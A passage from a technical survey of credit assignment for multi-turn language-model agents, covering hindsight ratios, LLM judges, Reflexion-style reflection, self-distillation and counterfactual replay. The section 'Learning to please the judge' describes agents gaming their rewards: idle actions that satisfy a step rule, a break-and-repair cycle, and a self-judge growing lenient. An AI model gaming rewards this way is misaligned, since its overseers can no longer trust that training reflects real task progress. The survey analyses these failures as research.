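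This is probably because the hindsight prompt changes the task. RELACE's template replaces the user's request with an instruction to reach the exact final page or observation, so the model's recorded reasoning about the original request fits the prompt poorly. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that adding the outcome gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Chakrabarti and Indurthi call their scores practical proxies that measure "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

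An exact final observation can also reveal which action the agent took, and COCOA addresses this problem. In one of RELACE's household examples, the agent has to cool a potato and takes potato 2 from a table that also holds potato 4, which would presumably have worked just as well. If the final observation names potato 2, the hindsight prompt makes that choice look important.

Averaging over tokens also shrinks the differences between hindsight ratios. When the chance of success is 0.3, no true hindsight ratio can exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, because Q cannot exceed 1. For a 100-token message, the per-token version of that maximum is only 1.012, so even a decisive message would barely change its own weight if the scores were accurate. Larger differences between weights must come mostly from something else, such as how well the wording fits the new prompt.

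### Actions the policy almost never takes

Hindsight ratios are least reliable for rare actions because the policy probability is in the denominator. In a state with a value of 0.3, an error of 0.01 in the hindsight probability changes the estimated Q by 0.015 if the policy probability is 0.2, but by 0.3 if it is 0.01. For language models, nearly every complete message is rare. A message of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Averaging over tokens avoids such tiny numbers but also shrinks the ratio.

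The weighted formula also has trouble with actions that rarely succeed. Suppose an action succeeds 1% of the time in a state with a value of 0.3. Its credit is −29 when it succeeds and zero when it fails, so an agent may need hundreds of attempts to learn that it is bad. If the action never succeeds, its credit is always zero, although its true advantage is −0.3. The formula for Q is correct in this case, because a hindsight probability of zero gives a Q of zero.

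Limiting the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2 prevents extreme credits, but it treats a true ratio of 2.5 as 1.2. GraphHCA avoids dividing by tiny probabilities but has very few examples. When all eight attempts in a group visit the state, an action with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of such groups. If it appears once and that attempt succeeds, the graph may give it a near-perfect value from that one episode. TreeHCA collects more examples, but it draws its alternatives from the same policy, so a pair includes the rare action only 2% of the time.

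## Language models that judge each turn after the outcome

A trainer can also give the finished transcript to a language model and ask which turns helped. This hindsight judge assesses the turns directly, so the trainer doesn't have to estimate action probabilities. The judge reads each new episode, whereas in LaRe a language model wrote the scoring program before training began.

The trainer chooses what the judge sees, such as the task, the turns and the final score. The judge returns a label, a score or a list of responsible turns. A program then converts this answer into a number, rescales it against other attempts and combines it with the outcome advantage. Accurate labels can still produce poor credit if the program handles them badly.

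### AgentEvolver: one label for every turn

*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) puts an episode's task, actions, observations and final score into one prompt. The judge, Qwen-Max, writes a brief analysis of each step and labels the step GOOD or BAD.

The instructions depend on the score. If it is positive, a step that contributed to the solution is GOOD, and an irrelevant, neutral or harmful step is BAD. If the score is zero or negative, a step is GOOD only if it corrected or reduced an error. So the coding agent's first turn, which opened the right file, would be GOOD in a successful episode and probably BAD in a failed one, even though the action and the state are the same.

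A GOOD step earns +1 and a BAD step −1. The program averages the labels within each attempt, then computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these averages across the group. The rescaled label for turn t is

r̂ₜ = (rₜ − μ) / σ.

The program normalises the outcome separately, as GRPO does, and adds it to the last turn only. Each turn's advantage is its reward-to-go:

Aₜ = α (r̂ₜ + … + r̂_T) + R̂.

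Here R̂ is the normalised outcome, and α, usually 0.1, sets the weight of the labels.

Suppose the judge labels the four turns of the coding episode GOOD, BAD, GOOD and GOOD, and the average labels of the ten attempts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A GOOD label then adds 0.2 and a BAD label subtracts 0.2. The normalised outcome is still 1.22.

| Turn | Label | Weighted label | Outcome added | Advantage |
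|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file | GOOD | +0.2 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Makes a bad edit | BAD | −0.2 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Repairs the edit | GOOD | +0.2 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Submits | GOOD | +0.2 | 1.22 | 1.42 |

The bad edit gets more credit than GRPO's 1.22, even though the judge labelled it correctly. Its own label subtracts 0.2, but the two GOOD labels after it add 0.4. The judge has already considered how each turn contributed to the result, but the reward-to-go still adds the repair's label to the bad edit's credit.

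This formula differs from the paper's description of the experiments, in which the program normalised over individual steps and BAD could count as 0 or −1. With step-level normalisation and −1 for BAD, the labels in the example would have half the effect, and the bad edit would get 1.32, still more than under GRPO.

Zhai and colleagues tested the labels and the outcome separately on two benchmarks. In AppWorld, an agent completes tasks in simulated apps by calling their programming interfaces. BFCL v3 tests tool use over several rounds. The table gives average success rates in percent for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

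| Training signal | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 17.8 | 29.8 | 41.8 |
| Outcome only | 33.6 | 54.6 | 49.0 | 60.3 |
| Labels only | 20.2 | 42.5 | 51.3 | 63.4 |
| Both | 38.4 | 59.2 | 56.8 | 64.9 |

Using both signals worked best in every column. Labels alone did worse than the outcome alone on AppWorld and on the average over both benchmarks, but better on BFCL, so Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that labels alone do worse doesn't hold for each benchmark. The agent trained on labels still benefited indirectly from the outcome, because the judge's input included the final score. That score also came from a language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which compared the agents' attempts at synthetic training tasks with reference solutions.

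The labels also sped up learning. On AppWorld, the 14-billion-parameter model trained with them took 40 steps to reach 90% of the best result from outcome-only training, while outcome-only training took 90 steps to reach the same level. On BFCL, the figures were 20 and 60. The paper doesn't report how much these results varied between training runs.

### Criteria, roles and probabilities

Three later methods replace the GOOD and BAD labels with more detailed judgements.

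*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is designed to train agents on tasks with no program to check success, so its judge never sees the true outcome. For each task, GPT-5.4 writes a list of pass-or-fail criteria based on the instructions and the agent's attempts. If the task is to approve payment requests, one criterion might be that the agent checked the available funds first. The judge marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and names the turns responsible. *DRACO* discards criteria that no attempt failed.

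If an episode passes p criteria and fails f, its reward is (p − f)/(p + f). A turn's quality Q is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. If no criterion cites a turn, it gets the average quality of the other turns.

The evidence about a single turn is often thin, since the median turn has one citation. In one real episode of seven turns, the agent passed two criteria and failed three. The first two turns got the highest possible quality because their only citation came from a broad criterion that covered six turns and that the agent passed. The episode's reward was −0.2, but the other attempts did worse on average, so GRPO gave the episode a positive advantage. The first two turns then received three times as much total credit as the two lowest-rated turns.

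*TRIAGE* (2026) sorts turns into four roles, each with a fixed number of points:

- Decisive progress completes a necessary part of the task and earns 1.
- Useful exploration reveals relevant information and earns 0.5.
- A harmless turn that makes no progress earns −0.1.
- Regression earns −0.5. It includes damage, such as a wrong edit, and repetition that reveals nothing new.

The exploration role gives credit for turns such as reading an error log. The judge receives up to five turns on either side of the one it is rating, but not the official result. On WebShop, trained agents finished in about seven turns, so the window often covers most of the episode and can give clues to the result.

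Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. One request contains the task, the log of actions and observations, and whether the episode succeeded. For every step, it asks whether that step made progress towards completing the task. The program converts each probability p into a credit:

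c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities over all steps in the group. The minimum of 0.1 stops tiny differences from becoming large credits.

### How the number joins the outcome

*TRIAGE* adds λ times the role's points to GRPO's advantage, with λ = 0.2 in most experiments, then rescales the results across the batch. Fan and colleagues add w times the credit c, with w = 1 on ALFWorld and 0.3 on WebShop. Neither method adds the credits of later turns to an earlier turn's credit.

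Gandhi and colleagues instead divide the existing advantage A among the turns. In an episode with a positive advantage, a turn's weight w is its quality Q, and in one with a negative advantage it is 1 − Q. If turn t has nₜ tokens and the turns have N tokens in total, each token in turn t receives

aₜ = A · N wₜ / (nₜ Σ w).

The next table applies all the rules to the coding episode. We assume that DRACO's criteria also give the episode an advantage of 1.22, that every criterion citing the bad edit failed and all the others passed, and that the turns are equally long. For TRIAGE, the turns' roles are exploration, regression, decisive and decisive, and the table omits the final rescaling. The decision model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6. The group mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.3 and w = 1.

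| Turn | GRPO | AgentEvolver | DRACO | TRIAGE | Decision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file | 1.22 | 1.62 | 1.63 | 1.32 | 2.22 |
| Makes a bad edit | 1.22 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.12 | −0.11 |
| Repairs the edit | 1.22 | 1.62 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 2.56 |
| Submits | 1.22 | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 1.56 |

Only the decision model gives the bad edit a negative advantage, and the sign depends on the weight w. With w = 0.3, the advantage would be +0.82.

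DRACO preserves the sum of the advantages over all tokens, but the guarantee of Theorem 1 doesn't apply because it concerns the sum of the rewards. DRACO's rule also gives the tokens of short turns very large advantages. If the four turns had 100, 300, 380 and 20 tokens, each token of the submission would get 16.3 and each token of the repair 0.86. Gandhi and colleagues intend this, so that an agent cannot gain influence by writing more. They also state that the update is exactly GRPO's when all the verdicts agree, but by their formula the turns then have equal total advantages, so the tokens of short turns still get more than those of long ones.

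*TRIAGE* argues that its correction leaves the policy gradient unbiased because role labels are a kind of baseline. But subtracting a baseline keeps the gradient unbiased only if the baseline doesn't depend on the action, and the role describes the action. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their credit is an extra objective that can change which policy the agent learns.

In their WebShop experiments, normalising reasonable scores created a bad incentive. An untrained agent often buys the wrong product, so purchases score below average and searches well above. When the researchers used a single mean for all steps, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. The researchers therefore compared each step only with steps of the same kind, such as one purchase with the other purchases in the group. The credits for each kind then add up to zero, and the outcome alone determines whether the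 agent should buy or keep looking.

### Checking the judge's labels

*TRIAGE* compared its judge with people. Two annotators labelled 135 turns from 18 episodes and agreed on 88% of them, and a senior annotator settled the rest. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which both missed cases and false alarms lower.

| Judge | Regressions in successes | Regressions in failures | Exploration in failures |
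|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 29.2 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 86.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 72.7 | 86.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 88.6 | 83.3 | 88.9 |

The judges had the most trouble finding harmful turns in successful episodes, where giving every turn equal credit most needs correcting. Letting the model reason before answering helped much more there than using a larger model. These scores are based on only 35 such turns, so the gap between the 8- and 32-billion-parameter judges means little.

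Poor labels also harmed training. With the 8-billion-parameter judge and no reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 76.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 65.4% of WebShop tasks, below GRPO's 79.6% and 70.1%.

The hand labels show whether people and the judge agree on a turn's role, but not whether the turn changed the outcome. *TRIAGE* acknowledges that proving a turn was necessary would require changing it in the environment.

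Gandhi and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with a cheaper judge, the agent's own model. Given the same criteria, the two agreed on 89.4% of about 60,700 verdicts. A judge that always answered "pass" would have reached 72% agreement. The agent's model was more lenient than GPT-5.4, passing 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed and failing only 1.3% of those it passed. The researchers had no human verdicts for comparison, so these figures measure only agreement between the two models.

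### Gains and costs

The table gives one main result for each method. The agents, test sets and training budgets differ, so the gains are not directly comparable.

| Source and judge | Agent and benchmark | Outcome only | With judge | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, Qwen-Max | 14B, AppWorld | 54.6% | 59.2% | Not given |
| Gandhi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 27B, AppWorld | 80.0% | 85.3% | $1,607 per run |
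| Gandhi and colleagues, agent's own model | 27B, AppWorld | 80.0% | 81.1% | $316 per run |
| *TRIAGE*, Qwen3-8B | 7B, WebShop | 70.1% | 77.2% | 1.9 times GRPO's time per step |
| Fan and colleagues, Jev 1.13 | 1.5B, WebShop | 59.1% | 72.2% | Under $20 per run |

Only part of DRACO's gain comes from giving turns different amounts of credit. Training on the same kind of criteria with equal credit for every turn reached 82.1%, so varying the credit added 3.2 points. With a fixed list of criteria for all tasks, it added only 0.8 points. The researchers trained each setting once, so they did not measure how much results vary between runs.

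In the *TRIAGE* experiments, doubling GRPO's training steps, which more than matched the judge's running time, raised its WebShop score only to 73.4%. Asking the same judge for a single progress score instead of a role gave 72.1%. Roles therefore helped more than extra computation or a dense score alone. On ALFWorld, TRIAGE reached 87.5%, about the same as GiGPO's 87.8%, which required no judge.

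The decision model raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0% in familiar rooms and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones. Adding it to methods that already assigned credit to individual steps produced smaller gains. On WebShop, it raised GiGPO from 66.1% to 69.6% and GraphGPO, which uses a graph of visited states, from 73.8% to 75.9%.

Fan and colleagues report that a leading language model costs tens to hundreds of times as much as the decision model. They measured this on samples from four benchmarks for locating errors, not during agent training. In training, GPT-5.4 cost about 17 cents per episode in DRACO, compared with about a tenth of a cent for the decision model. These two figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.4 also wrote the criteria and the episodes were different.

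### When labels contradict the outcome

AgentEvolver's labels can outweigh the outcome in long episodes because the program adds them up. Suppose an episode of 30 turns succeeds, but its average label is one standard deviation below the group's. The labels contribute 0.1 × 30 × (−1) = −3 to the first turn and the outcome adds 1.22, so the first turn has an advantage of −1.78 even though the episode succeeded. This calculation normalises over whole attempts. Normalising over individual steps would usually make the effect smaller.

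TRIAGE limits the judge's influence to a small correction, so the outcome usually determines the direction of the update. In the coding example, correctly labeling the bad edit reduces its credit only from 1.22 to 1.12.

DRACO never reverses the sign of the advantage. If every verdict in an episode with a positive advantage is a failure, all the weights are zero and the formula would divide by zero, so the program gives every token equal credit. It therefore ignores the judge's verdicts when they all contradict the advantage. The conflict is between the criteria and the attempt's ranking in its group, because DRACO does not use the true outcome in training.

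If all the attempts in a group fail, GRPO's outcome advantages are zero, and the judge supplies the only information about which turns helped. In the first round of Fan and colleagues' training, this happened in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. In those ALFWorld groups, only a fifth of the steps involved going somewhere new, opening something or handling an object, but these steps made up nearly all of the top-scoring tenth. Those choices look sensible, but there was no successful attempt to check them against.

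### Episodes too long for one prompt

AgentEvolver's judge can read a whole episode partly because episodes stop after 30 steps. A software-repair episode of 131,000 tokens may not fit in a judge's prompt, or may cost too much to judge in full. A summary would be shorter but could omit distinctions the judge needs. If it records only that the agent edited the file until the tests passed, the judge can't label a bad edit and its later repair separately.

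Zhai and colleagues suggest that a similar loss affected agents that periodically summarised their own history, because the summaries could omit essential dependencies. Their experiment was about the agent's memory, so it is only indirect evidence about judges.

A local window like TRIAGE's keeps the exact wording but leaves out distant effects. If an edit at turn 10 breaks a test that the agent first runs at turn 40, the edit and the failure never appear in the same window. The method also needs a judge call for every turn, so the compute it uses grows with the length of the episode.

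### Learning to please the judge

An agent that trains on a judge's labels can learn to earn good labels without getting better at the task. With α = 0.3, AgentEvolver's 14-billion-parameter agent reached 45% on AppWorld after 20 training steps, compared with 28% for outcome-only training. By the end of training, it had fallen to 43%, while outcome-only training had reached 55% and the runs with α at 0.1 and 0.2 had reached about 59%. Zhai and colleagues say that the agent may have overfitted to the judge's labels, but they did not test this directly.

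An agent could exploit the labels through the combination rule, even if the judge labels every turn correctly. Suppose most turns in a group are BAD, so the average label is −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A GOOD label then adds 0.3 and a BAD label subtracts only 0.1. An agent that breaks a file and then repairs it gains 0.2 over the two turns, and it could repeat the cycle.

When Fan and colleagues replaced their decision model with a simple rule, the agent exploited the step reward. The rule gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step with the same result, and 0 to all other actions. The ALFWorld agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds it succeeded on 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model.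 The decision model scored those idle actions near zero, and the agent almost stopped taking them. Each result comes from a single run.

Fixed criteria also become less informative as an agent learns to satisfy them. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, the agent met about 95% of the criteria on a fixed list within roughly 25 training steps. Averaged over training, the verdicts did not distinguish between turns in 76% of episodes. Writing new criteria during training reduced this share to 48%.

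Using the agent as its own judge adds another risk, because the judge changes whenever the agent does. Gandhi and colleagues gave successive versions of the agent the judging tasks that GPT-5.4 had already done. Of the criteria GPT-5.4 had marked as failed, the agent passed 22% in the first quarter of training and 35% in the last. GPT-5.4 had supplied the rewards in that run, so the agent had gained nothing by becoming more lenient. In the final self-judging method, the model reasons first, and a criterion counts as passed only after three separate passes.

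## Written reflection on failed attempts as credit assignment

The judges in the previous section often explain their verdicts, but the trainer uses only their numbers. An agent can also keep the explanation. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a language-model agent writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads these notes before trying the same task again. Later researchers turned similar notes into a training signal.

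### Reflexion: attempt, review, retry

In Reflexion, an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model reads the transcript and the score and writes a short account of the failure. The account is stored in a memory, usually limited to one to three accounts, which the actor reads at the start of its next attempt. The loop continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out.

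These accounts assign credit in the sense that they can name a step and a better action. A coding agent might write, "My second edit deleted the check for empty input. I should have kept it." Like the definition of faithful credit, this note compares a step with a stated alternative, but it doesn't estimate how much the alternative would have raised the chance of success. The credit also doesn't have to sum to the outcome, so two accounts of the same failure can each attribute all of it to a different turn. Deleting the notes erases the lesson because the model's weights never change. A lesson from one task also may not help with another.

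A reflection can help even if its diagnosis is wrong. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp there. It wrote afterwards that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and added that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, and switched on the lamp. The useful part of the note was therefore the lamp's location rather than the advice about order.

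Agents using Reflexion solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 trials. Reflexion raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another Python set. On WebShop, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections were not helpful.

### Reflection compared with retrying

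An agent that may retry until it succeeds will often solve more tasks without learning anything, so an agent that reflects should be compared with one that retries without reflecting. On ALFWorld, the agent without reflection stopped improving after six or seven trials and ended 22 percentage points behind the one that reflected. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, agents that only retried never solved a question they had failed the first time. In one version of this test, Shinn and colleagues also gave the agent the transcript of its last attempt. Adding a written reflection improved accuracy by 8 percentage points over the transcript alone.

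The researchers separated the parts further on 50 hard programming problems in Rust, where the agent could write its own tests.

| Self-written tests | Written reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so chance could explain much of it. Still, the drop to 52% plausibly happened because the agent couldn't tell without tests whether its program already worked, so it kept revising and broke correct code.

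When the agent writes bad tests, it can accept a wrong program and never reflect on it. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

### RICOL: an advantage from a written review

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) turns written feedback into numerical credit. Its method for estimating credit is called RICL, and RICOL is the training method built on it. For each state in a finished episode, a reviewer model reads what happened from there on, including the rewards, and writes advice f for that state. The agent's own model then computes the probability of each action again, with the advice in its prompt. If π₀ is the original policy and π′(a | s) = π₀(a | s, f), the credit is

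A(s, a) = β [ log π′(a | s) − log π₀(a | s) + log Z(s) ],

averaged over several episodes. The constant β sets the scale, and Z(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The more an action's probability rises after the model reads the advice, the more credit the action gets.

In the earlier example, the coding agent makes a bad edit or a good one with equal probability, and their true advantages are −0.3 and +0.3. Suppose the advice changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8. If Z makes the average credit zero, the edits get credits of −0.69β and +0.69β, which match the true advantages when β = 0.43. More forceful advice might change the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95. With the same β, the credits would be −0.64 and +0.64, although the edits' effects are the same. The size of the credit therefore depends on how strongly the model responds to the wording.

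The proof shows that for any two policies, there is some reward function for which the formula gives the advantage. This holds for bad advice too, so an experiment is needed to show whether the credit reflects the reward of the actual task.

The RICL experiment used a corridor of ten cells, where the agent fetches a key at one end and unlocks a door at the other, because the exact advantages are easy to calculate there. RICL needed about 10 episodes to estimate them as accurately as Monte Carlo estimation, which averages complete returns, did with about 1,000. But RICL's language model had prior knowledge of what keys are for, which Monte Carlo estimation lacks.

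RICL also gave high credit to the state where the agent picks up the key and to an earlier state where this agent often failed to head for it. When the researchers instead asked a language model to name the critical state in each of 1,000 episodes, it identified only the pick-up. The earlier state matters because of this agent's weakness, which RICL accounts for by comparing the advised policy with the original one.

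RICOL then trains the agent towards a mixture of the two policies, proportional to π₀^(1−α) · π′^α, where α limits how far each update goes. The test environment was BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions and six possible actions. The agent was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini wrote the advice. On four tasks, RICOL reached about the same success rates as PPO. It needed roughly a tenth as many environment steps as a 3-billion-parameter PPO agent and a fiftieth as many as a small network trained from scratch. It also outperformed GPT-4o mini acting alone, so the agent was not merely copying that model. Reflexion learned quickly at first but soon stopped improving.

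The comparison with PPO isn't entirely like for like, because the large PPO agent was a Qwen model instead of a Llama model and had no reviewer. RICOL's training also had a second stage that used the environment's real rewards as advantages, so its final success rates don't come from written advice alone.

RICOL applies each piece of advice only to the state that prompted it, which avoids some of Reflexion's difficulty with transfer. In a test on 1,000 episodes, the agent chose an expert's action 7.2 percentage points more often with advice from the same episode than with advice from a different one.

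### Training a model to match its own behaviour after feedback

Several methods from 2026 use the same change in probabilities without a separate reviewer. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the model answers a programming question, receives feedback such as an error message, and then scores its original answer again with the feedback in the prompt. This second reading acts as the teacher, and the model without the feedback is the student. Each token's advantage is

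log π(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) − log π(token | question, earlier tokens).

This method, SDPO, reached 48.8% on recent competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues gave every token in an answer the same averaged advantage, so part of the gain came from the extra information in the feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of the effect on expected reward.

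These problems take one response each. For agents that take many turns, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, developed HINT, which works as follows:

1. The agent attempts each task once.
2. The same model reads the finished transcript and the outcome, and writes a short diagnosis of each turn. It can leave a turn blank.
3. For each diagnosed turn, a slowly updated copy of the model scores the original tokens again. Its prompt contains the history up to that turn, the environment's reply, the outcome and the diagnosis, but none of the agent's later actions.
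4. The trainer adjusts the agent so that its token probabilities, without the diagnosis, move closer to the copy's.

In one episode, a customer-service agent invented a customer's details and searched for the account by name and postcode. The environment returned only a message that it could not find the user. A teacher given only this message mainly corrected the invented details. When the teacher was also given a diagnosis of the failure, its correction shifted to the earlier choice of search tool.

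Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of teacher on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers, and on WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent. The first two columns are for a 4-billion-parameter model and the last two for a 30-billion-parameter one.

| Training | Retail, 4B | WebShop, 4B | Retail, 30B | WebShop, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 21.8 | 33.6 | 32.7 |
| Teacher sees a full successful episode | 22.5 | 17.4 | 26.1 | 25.9 |
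| Teacher sees the environment's reply | 30.4 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 44.3 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 65.0 | 47.9 | 76.3 |
| HINT | 34.9 | 68.8 | 50.1 | 79.9 |

HINT's lead over GRPO is small, but HINT used one attempt per task instead of eight, and about half the computing time on the retail tasks with the smaller model. GRPO and HINT each had three training runs, while the other methods had only one each.

The most informative teacher made the agent perform worse than it did without training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying. For example, if the successful episode contains an order number that the agent has not yet asked the customer for, a teacher that has read the episode will favour entering the number immediately, which teaches the agent to guess. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves more generally that moving a student towards a teacher with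 the usual measures of distance can make the student's policy worse, even if the teacher earns more reward.

About a third of HINT's diagnoses were wrong or empty, and these harmed training more when the trainer used them more directly. Training the smaller model to imitate the corrected actions that accompanied the diagnoses gave only 29.1% on the retail tasks. Turning the disagreement between teacher and student into a single reward per turn gave 31.4%, less than GRPO. HINT probably tolerates errors better because the teacher can still assign a high probability to a sensible action after reading a poor diagnosis.

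Newer results suggest that feedback alone is a weak training signal for agents. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained the agent to predict how the environment would respond to its actions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method beat SDPO by 6.4 points on τ-bench and 10.7 on AppWorld, and GRPO by 4.1 and 3.6. These margins imply that SDPO by itself did worse than GRPO on both benchmarks, the reverse of its result in competitive programming.

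### Wrong lessons that persist

A wrong reflection can mislead an agent on every later attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old Reflexion logs from GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed a reflection, at least half of the later reflections were nearly identical to earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to find. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

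A count of zero is extreme enough to justify checking the logs again. The paper reports an average of 7.6 trials to solve these tasks, but one of its tables lists none of them as solved. If the agents did solve them, their notes were about the wrong objects, which could mean that the researchers matched some logs to the wrong tasks.

Dixit and colleagues also reran the 16 tasks without memory. The agent solved two in one trial, compared with seven and eight trials in the original logs, and did not solve the other 14 in ten trials. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the notes were harmful in the two solved tasks. But the original agent also had no notes on its first attempt, so if "one trial" means the first attempt, the notes can't explain the difference. The 14 failures suggest that repeated reflections are often a sign that the agent cannot do the task.

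More specific feedback seems to reduce repetition. Reflections were repetitive in 82% of the WebShop tasks that needed them and 32% of the ALFWorld tasks, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. The rate was 17% for the HumanEval problems, where tests showed which case failed. The benchmarks also differ in other ways. On WebShop, more than half of the repetitive reflections described the failure, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which customer requirement the item did not meet.

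With GPT-4o mini, a newer but still dated model, every reflection named the right object. But the average share of near-copies fell only from 0.64 to 0.53, and the agent solved just two of the 16 tasks. Automatically listing the failed actions in the reflection prompt reduced the share to 0.10, and the agent solved three tasks.

*BenchTrace* (2026) tested how much of a reflection has to be correct for it to help. Agents avoided repeating a failure significantly more often when they had noticed it, found the right step and diagnosed the cause. Finding the right step without a correct diagnosis was associated with avoiding the failure less often. Numerical credit may have a similar problem, since an agent can't learn what to do instead from a negative number on the right step alone.

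RICOL appears to tolerate random errors in its feedback, since it still learned when researchers randomly flipped simple handwritten feedback so that only 70% of it was correct. Such errors average out, unlike those of a diagnosis that is wrong in the same way every time. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls such self-reinforcing error the central risk of reflective memory. One remedy it describes is to make the agent cite specific past events for each lesson.

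### Self-correction without outside feedback

Reflexion's results depend on some signal that an attempt has failed. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* cites several early critiques, including *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023), for the finding that self-correction without such a signal may not help and can make answers worse.

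The net effect of revision depends on how many wrong answers a model fixes and how many right answers it spoils, a distinction that *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) takes from earlier research. A model that fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones would go from 50 right answers out of 100 to 60. If it started with 80, it would drop to 78, because it would have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

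Stronger models' remaining errors may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. It is also unclear whether longer reasoning helps. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, including ones trained to reason, accuracy during self-correction was lower when the reasoning was longer. Harder questions may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, so this doesn't show that shortening the reasoning would help.

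## Testing credit by replaying episodes with a step changed

A written diagnosis, a judge's label or a predictor's score can identify the wrong step and still look reasonable. Replaying the episode is a more direct check. An experimenter restores the state before the step, makes the agent take a different action, and lets the episode continue. If the outcome changes often enough, the step mattered.

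### The quantity a replay estimates

In Zhang's notation, slightly simplified, the faithful credit of a step is

Δ(q; ρ) = E[R | z, a, ρ] − E[R | z, a′ drawn from q, ρ].

Here z is the restored state, a is the recorded action, and a′ is an alternative drawn from a stated distribution q. The protocol ρ covers everything after that action, including which policy continues the episode, how long it may run, which check scores the result, and how the experimenter handles randomness.

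As with the bad edit, the credit for the repair, which left a 0.9 chance of success, depends on the alternative.

| Alternative to the repair | Chance of success after it | Credit for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent would usually do there | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Submitting the broken code | 0 | +0.9 |
| Undoing the bad edit | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| A different repair that works as well | 0.9 | 0 |

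All four credits are correct, but only the first is the repair's advantage. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) measures a step's contribution by removing it, which can correspond to either of the first two rows. The credit is +0.6 if the agent chooses again after the repair is removed, and +0.9 if the recorded submission still follows.

### What a log can settle

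Zhang's survey contains two propositions about Δ. According to one, the average difference between the two branches is an unbiased estimate of Δ if the experimenter restores the same effective state, both actions can be executed there, and both branches use the same protocol. The effective state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as files, running processes and the agent's memory, whether or not it appears in the transcript.

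The other proposition is that text logs alone may not reveal even whether a step helped or hurt. A coding agent can illustrate Zhang's abstract example. The agent runs half the time on machine 1, where it installs a package with tool A, and half the time on machine 2, where it uses tool B. It knows which machine it is on, but the log doesn't record this. Every run succeeds. The log therefore shows identical histories, an even split between the tools, and only successes. It can't show what would have happened with the other tool.

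| Machine | Recorded run | Other tool, possibility X | Other tool, possibility Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A succeeds | B fails | B succeeds |
| 2 | B succeeds | A succeeds | A fails |

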